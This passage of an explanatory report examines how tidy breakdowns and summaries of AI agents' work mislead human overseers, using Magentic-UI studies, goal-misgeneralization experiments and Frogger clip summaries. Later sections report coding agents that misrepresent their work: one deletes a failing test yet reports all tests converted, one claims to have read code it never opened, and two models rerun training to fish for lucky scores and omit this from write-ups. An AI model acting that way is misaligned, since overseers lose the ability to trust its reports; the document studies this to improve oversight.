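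Differences in how hard the agent's work was to check would explain more of the results. In the trip task, people had the request in front of them and could compare it with the itinerary. In the restaurant game, where subgoal labels helped some players avoid bad advice, the due times were on the screen. But this compares studies with very different tasks, and arithmetic may be easier to check than web browsing however you display it.

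The controlled test of Magentic-UI is also a problem for this explanation, since the new display was supposed to make checking easier and people still caught no more mistakes. Perhaps it made only some checks easier. It helped people quickly find the evidence the agent had used, but not a better website that the agent had never opened. One participant in the earlier study of the displays complained, "We can only validate by the path they go through." To catch that kind of omission, people still had to redo much of the task themselves.

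People may not like a display that makes them check more. Sabouri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which features that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding versions, even though they did worse with them. This is another reason not to choose between displays by asking users which they prefer.

### Why 12 people can't settle it

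The studies of Magentic-UI are useful for finding out how people check an agent's work, but they are much too small to show whether one display is better than another. Suppose a new display really raises the share of mistakes people catch from 50% to 65%, which would be well worth having. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of judgements needed for each display is approximately

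n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two percentages, and the last term is the squared difference between them. This gives 7.85 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167 judgements of wrong outputs per display.

In the controlled test, people caught 13 of 24 mistakes with each display. This gives no sign that the new display helped, but it can't rule out that the display helped a lot or did harm. The real difference could plausibly be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the new display raised the share of mistakes caught from 50% to about 85%, and it would usually miss a much smaller one.

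The 167 judgements also have to be independent, but judgements by the same person usually aren't, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person judges m wrong outputs and the correlation between any two of that person's judgements is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wrong outputs per person and a correlation of 0.1, each display would need 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 320 from 32 people. That assumes a separate group for each display. Having the same people use both displays, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did, can reduce the number because differences between people partly cancel out.

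A larger study would need a wider range of mistakes as well as more people. The controlled test used only four different wrong answers, so one that was unusually easy or hard to spot could have changed the result considerably.

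## When has a tidy breakdown misled the people watching?

Tidy breakdowns have misled people in at least two studies. In one, people watched selected clips of game-playing agents and misjudged how good some of them were. In the other, people using a web agent accepted steps that it hadn't carried out the way they thought. In the best-known case, an agent seemed to collect keys in order to open chests, but there were no outside observers, so the case shows only how someone could be misled. Researchers have also documented language models giving false accounts of their own work, but they discovered this by checking, so they weren't misled themselves.

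### An agent that collected too many keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent collected a key by reaching it and opened a chest by reaching it with a key, which used up the key. It got a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Anyone watching the agent pick up keys and open chests would probably have divided its behaviour into "get a key" and "use it to open a chest".

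The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while there were still chests to open.

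Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. This worked well in training because there were plenty of chests. The agent also picked up keys more often than it opened chests, since each chest uses up a key, and this may have made collecting keys an easier goal to learn.

The evidence comes from watching the agent in mazes unlike those it had trained on. Langosco and colleagues also report much lower reward in the test mazes, but not how often the agent collected every key. More footage from training would have helped an observer little, as with the invented agent that fetched a key for a locked door.

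Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain what they saw. They tested rival labels more carefully in another game, CoinRun, where an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It might have learned to move right or to go to the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

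The reward estimates from the agent's critic were wrong in a different way. They were highest when the agent was touching the wall but hadn't yet passed through it. An overseer who inferred the subgoal from these estimates would have expected the agent to stop there, so a label can be wrong even when it comes from inside the agent.

### How often would an observer see the difference?

Later work has mostly looked for ways to prevent this kind of failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a separate replication of the CoinRun result, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were in the level.

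In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of keys and chests. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal unless the second kind made up at least about 10% of the mazes.

Ordinary training can miss the problem because pursuing the wrong goal reduces the average reward so little. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and only a share α of the mazes distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1%, the agent loses at most 0.01 per maze on average, which may be too little for training to correct.

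An observer has a similar problem. If 1% of the mazes could reveal the wrong goal, someone who watches 20 randomly chosen episodes has an 82% chance of seeing none of them (0.99²⁰ = 0.82). They would have to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing the agent in a maze built with too many keys is much quicker.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that look for mazes with high regret, which is the best possible reward in a maze minus the reward the agent gets. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible method still worked well even when revealing mazes were very rare. When the program estimated it from the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in that maze, the same method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Agents rarely do well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the program probably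 underestimated the best possible reward there and passed over the revealing mazes.

### Accurate clips, wrong expectations

A breakdown can mislead even when every piece of it is accurate. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed people short clips of agents playing Frogger. In this game, the player guides frogs across a busy road and then from log to log across a river to lily pads. The player has three lives and loses one if a frog is hit by a car, falls in the river, rides a log off the screen, or makes 100 moves without finishing the level.

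The researchers trained three agents with different strengths and weaknesses, then had each play 2,000 test games.

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost per game | Most common way to lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 4.6 | 1.7 | River (69%) |
| Sees cars from far away | 2.0 | 2.2 | Running out of moves (70%) |
| Very heavily punished for falling in the river | 1.0 | 3.0 | Cars (60%) |

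The second agent saw cars from so far away that it often ran out of moves while trying to avoid them. The third avoided the river so strongly that it never reached a lily pad.

A program selected the clips using 11 rules. The "best moments" were situations that the agent valued at least as highly as anything that could come next, and the "worst moments" were situations that it valued no more highly than anything that could come next. Most summaries contained four clips of about five seconds each, but one kind showed a single run from a bad moment to a good one.

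Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded five who had rushed or failed a quiz about the rules, leaving 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side. Participants said where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice, and rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

The researchers then compared these answers with the test games. The table gives some of the results for two of the questions. The formulas differ, but for both questions 0 means that people's answers matched the agent's record and 1 means they were as far from it as possible.

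| Clips shown | Level, well-tuned agent | Level, overcautious agent | Practice, well-tuned agent | Practice, overcautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Worst moments | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Half best, half worst | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Rare situations | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
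| One run from bad to good | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Of all 11 kinds of summary, summaries of the best moments gave people the most accurate idea of the well-tuned agent's level and one of the least accurate ideas of the overcautious agent's. Summaries of the worst moments were the least accurate for the well-tuned agent and the most accurate for the overcautious one. An overseer new to an agent doesn't know which kind it is, so they can't tell whether a one-sided selection is safe to rely on.

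These scores measure how wrong people were but not in which direction. The best moments probably made the overcautious agent look better than it was, because they left out the long waits beside the road.

Of these summaries, the single run from a bad moment to a good one is closest to a plan, because it shows the agent getting out of trouble and reaching something it values. People who saw it judged very accurately where the well-tuned agent needed practice. But they were almost as wrong about the overcautious agent's level as people who saw only its best moments.

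Mixing the clips didn't always help. People who saw an even mix of the well-tuned agent's best and worst moments judged less accurately where it needed practice than people who saw only one kind. People who saw a mix of common and rare situations judged well where both agents needed practice, but still judged the overcautious agent's level poorly.

For the third agent, the scores on the level and help questions were 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary. These scores probably reflect the formula more than the participants. The agent never got past the first level and lost all three lives in every game, so its record never varied. The formula compares how two sets of values are spread, and it gives a distance close to 1 when one set barely varies and the other varies a lot.

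These were real observers, and their expectations were measurably wrong. However, the researchers told them they were watching "players" and wanted them to believe the players were human. People might generalise more carefully from a few clips if they knew they were watching a program. The observers may also have rated the three agents relative to one another, since the videos appeared side by side.

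### Steps that didn't happen as described

The clearest example of someone believing a false step comes from the first of the Magentic-UI studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Magentic-UI shows the browser in a panel next to the log, so the participant could have checked the cart there.

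In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, though residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In a third task, the agent had to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. In most failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although the heading was visible.

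Some people also saw a warning sign and carried on. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. The study was too small to show how common any of this is, but it shows that people can accept false or incomplete steps even when they have the evidence available.

### False reports from coding agents

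Language models also give false accounts of work they have just done. Transluce, an organisation that investigates how AI systems behave, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to take actions it hadn't taken. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) presents Transluce's analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of misrepresented success.

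In one example, a developer wanted an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted that test. Its reasoning text mentioned the deletion, but its final summary had the line "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick and a count of 16 converted tests for that file. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect a test was missing. The example doesn't show whether the developer believed the summary.

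*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (a different Zhang, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents in which the agent later admitted that its report had been wrong. Most often, the agent had overstated how well the task had gone. In other cases, it had misreported what it observed, cited evidence that didn't support its claim, or given a faulty technical explanation. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes. Because the study started from admissions, it leaves out false reports that nobody questioned, which are the most likely to have deceived someone.

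Sometimes a simple record is enough to disprove an agent's report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a staged security audit in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to check a 100-file program containing four planted defects. The agent told the user that it had read the full source code, but the transcript shows that it opened only 41 of the files and read 42% of the lines. It found none of the defects, three of which were in files it never opened. A real client would have believed that the agent had checked the whole program.

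### A report can mislead without a false sentence

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment and 15% on a stricter one, while Fable 5's brought no improvement.

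The two models' write-ups gave a better impression of their work. When the models were struggling, both repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average.

Fable 5 wrote in its working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention reruns at all. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of methods that did little, presenting them as new and barely acknowledging the existing work they drew on.

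The write-ups were misleading because of what they left out, much like the clips of the overcautious Frogger agent, though Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The reviewers avoided being misled by checking the results and reading the models' working. But they had to do this for every result, which reduces the benefit of handing the research to an AI.

### Three causes and how to check for them

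Most of these cases have one of three causes, and each cause needs a different check.

| Cause | Cases | Check that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The label assumes a purpose | The agent that seemed to collect keys for the chests | Try a maze with more keys than chests |
| The breakdown leaves out alternatives or failures | Selected Frogger clips | Watch randomly chosen games and look at the full results |
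| | Unreported training reruns | Ask for a list of every run |
| | The price for Washington residents | List the agent's assumptions and the options it didn't consider |
| People take a mark or statement of completion as evidence | The pizza order | Look in the cart |
| | The deleted test | Compare the test files before and after |
| | The security audit | Compare the files opened with the files in the program |

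The estimated aquarium price has features of all three. People could assume that the agent had looked the price up, the answer didn't make the gap obvious enough, and a finished calculation looked like proof that the agent had found everything it needed. Asking for the web page that showed the youth price would have exposed the problem, because the agent's record contained no such page.

A check for one cause can easily miss another. Randomly chosen games would have given people a fairer picture of the Frogger agents, but random training mazes would almost never have exposed the agent that collected too many keys. Looking in the cart shows whether the fries are there, but comparing the aquarium total with the agent's own figures wouldn't reveal that residents pay a different price. Checking each step separately also won't reveal harm that appears only when the steps are combined.

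The checks also differ in who can do them. Anyone can look in a shopping cart. A person will only think to ask for a list of every run if they suspect the report left some out, and they can only get one if someone kept the records. Building a maze with too many keys requires control over the agent's surroundings, which usually only developers have.

The useful checks all rely on something other than the agent's summary, such as the browser, the files or its behaviour in a new situation. Passing one of these checks may still prove less than it seems to. In the security audit, the agent opened one of the four files that contained a planted defect but missed the defect. If it had opened all 100 files, its claim to have read the whole program might have been true, but its audit could still have been poor.
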